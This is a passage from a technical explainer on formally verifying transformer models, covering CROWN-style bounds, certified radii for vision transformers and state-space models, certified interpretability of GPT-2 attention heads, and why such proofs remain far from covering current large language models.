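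With one layer, optimising α made little difference compared with Shi and colleagues' planes. With six layers, it increased the certified radius by a factor of up to 3.6, and for TinyBERT by up to about 2.7. The quicker rule from CROWN and DeepPoly, which sets each α to 0 or 1, reached a factor of 1.8 with six layers but sometimes did worse than Shi and colleagues' planes, while optimising α did worse on only one of the 1,400 tasks.

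The proofs for the competition's vision transformers also cover the whole model, and here the changes apply to the actual input, the pixels. The two networks have two and three layers, with three attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel) each. They correctly classify about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images. α,β-CROWN produced 123 proofs for them at a radius of 1/255.

Long texts are also harder to verify for models that read one token at a time, such as recurrent networks and state-space models, because errors can build up with each token. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested several verifiers on both kinds of model. None of the verifiers certified a single document for any normally trained model. Even with interval-based training, CROWN was not always practical. On a version of Mamba, a state-space model, trained this way, CROWN finished on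 only 5 of 30 short documents, with a median of 1,268 seconds per bound, and timed out on the other 25.

### Parts of GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied individual attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They wanted to prove that the token a head gives the most weight stays the same when every coordinate of every token's embedding changes by up to ε.

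Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which extend DeepZ's noise symbols by allowing products of symbols. If q and k both equal e1, then qk is e1², which lies between 0 and 1. This gives the exact minimum of 1 for f = qk + 1, the function for which the average of L1 and L2 gave only 0. They also use the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But if the first is 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the tie is impossible.

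Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice. At ε = 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. They certified the better head on 95% of the sentences at ε = 0.001 and on none at ε = 0.002.

Plain intervals did better than CROWN on GPT-2, possibly because of the products in attention. For f = qk + 1 with q = k = x, intervals give a lower bound of 0, while L1 or L2 alone gives −2. A transformer multiplies many such pairs in every layer.

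The proofs for the first layer are strict. For deeper layers and for the model's prediction of the next token, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation and add an allowance for its error. They estimate this allowance from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which was 2 for whole-model tests on GPT-2. A sample can miss the largest error, so these results are not strict proofs. Attacks and sampling found no counterexample in 450 tests. The method can also calculate the allowance with a proven formula, but the result is much looser.

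Zhang and colleagues calculate that a radius ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no sentence except the original.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use regions that do contain other sentences. They enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex hull, so one region covers every combination of synonyms. They then try to prove that the outputs of a language model layer and of a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it differ by at most δ in every coordinate. For an early layer of GPT-2, they typically proved this for a δ below 1. The differences were larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that these larger differences were real.

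These certificates cover one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's region from the values that altered sentences produce there, instead of carrying the synonym region through all the earlier layers. Each proof is valid for its layer's region, but some combinations of synonyms may produce values outside it.

### The distance to a current language model

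None of these results comes close to proving how a current large language model behaves. The strict proofs for GPT-2 cover only parts of the model, and the whole-model proofs cover small classifiers. Some open-weight models from 2025 had about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. Current models also write answers of thousands of tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so if a region allows two different first tokens, the verifier must follow two different continuations. Verifying even GPT-2 directly with an exact solver is intractable, so *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) targets small circuits within a model.

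Tighter bounds and more memory would help with these difficulties, but not with stating the property to be proved. A verifier needs a region of inputs and an objective f, and nobody has a formula for "the answer is harmless". A second network could score the answers, but the proof would then be only as meaningful as those scores.

The region is also hard to define. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) considers properties that must hold for every text up to some length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, and the paper points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try essentially all of them in the worst case. Linear bounds use the model's weights and can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but a box large enough to contain the embeddings of all those texts would be far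 too large to give a useful bound.

A region based on synonyms is smaller, but the property may be false there. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of their tests. Tighter bounds could not prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases, and some of the new predictions may be reasonable.

A property that is practical to verify can leave out a lot, as the competition's sentence classifiers show. One of these classifiers must recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's creators generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into vectors of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those vectors. The verifier must prove that the small classifier labels every point in the box correctly. The box can miss paraphrases that nobody generated and include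 points that correspond to no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors.
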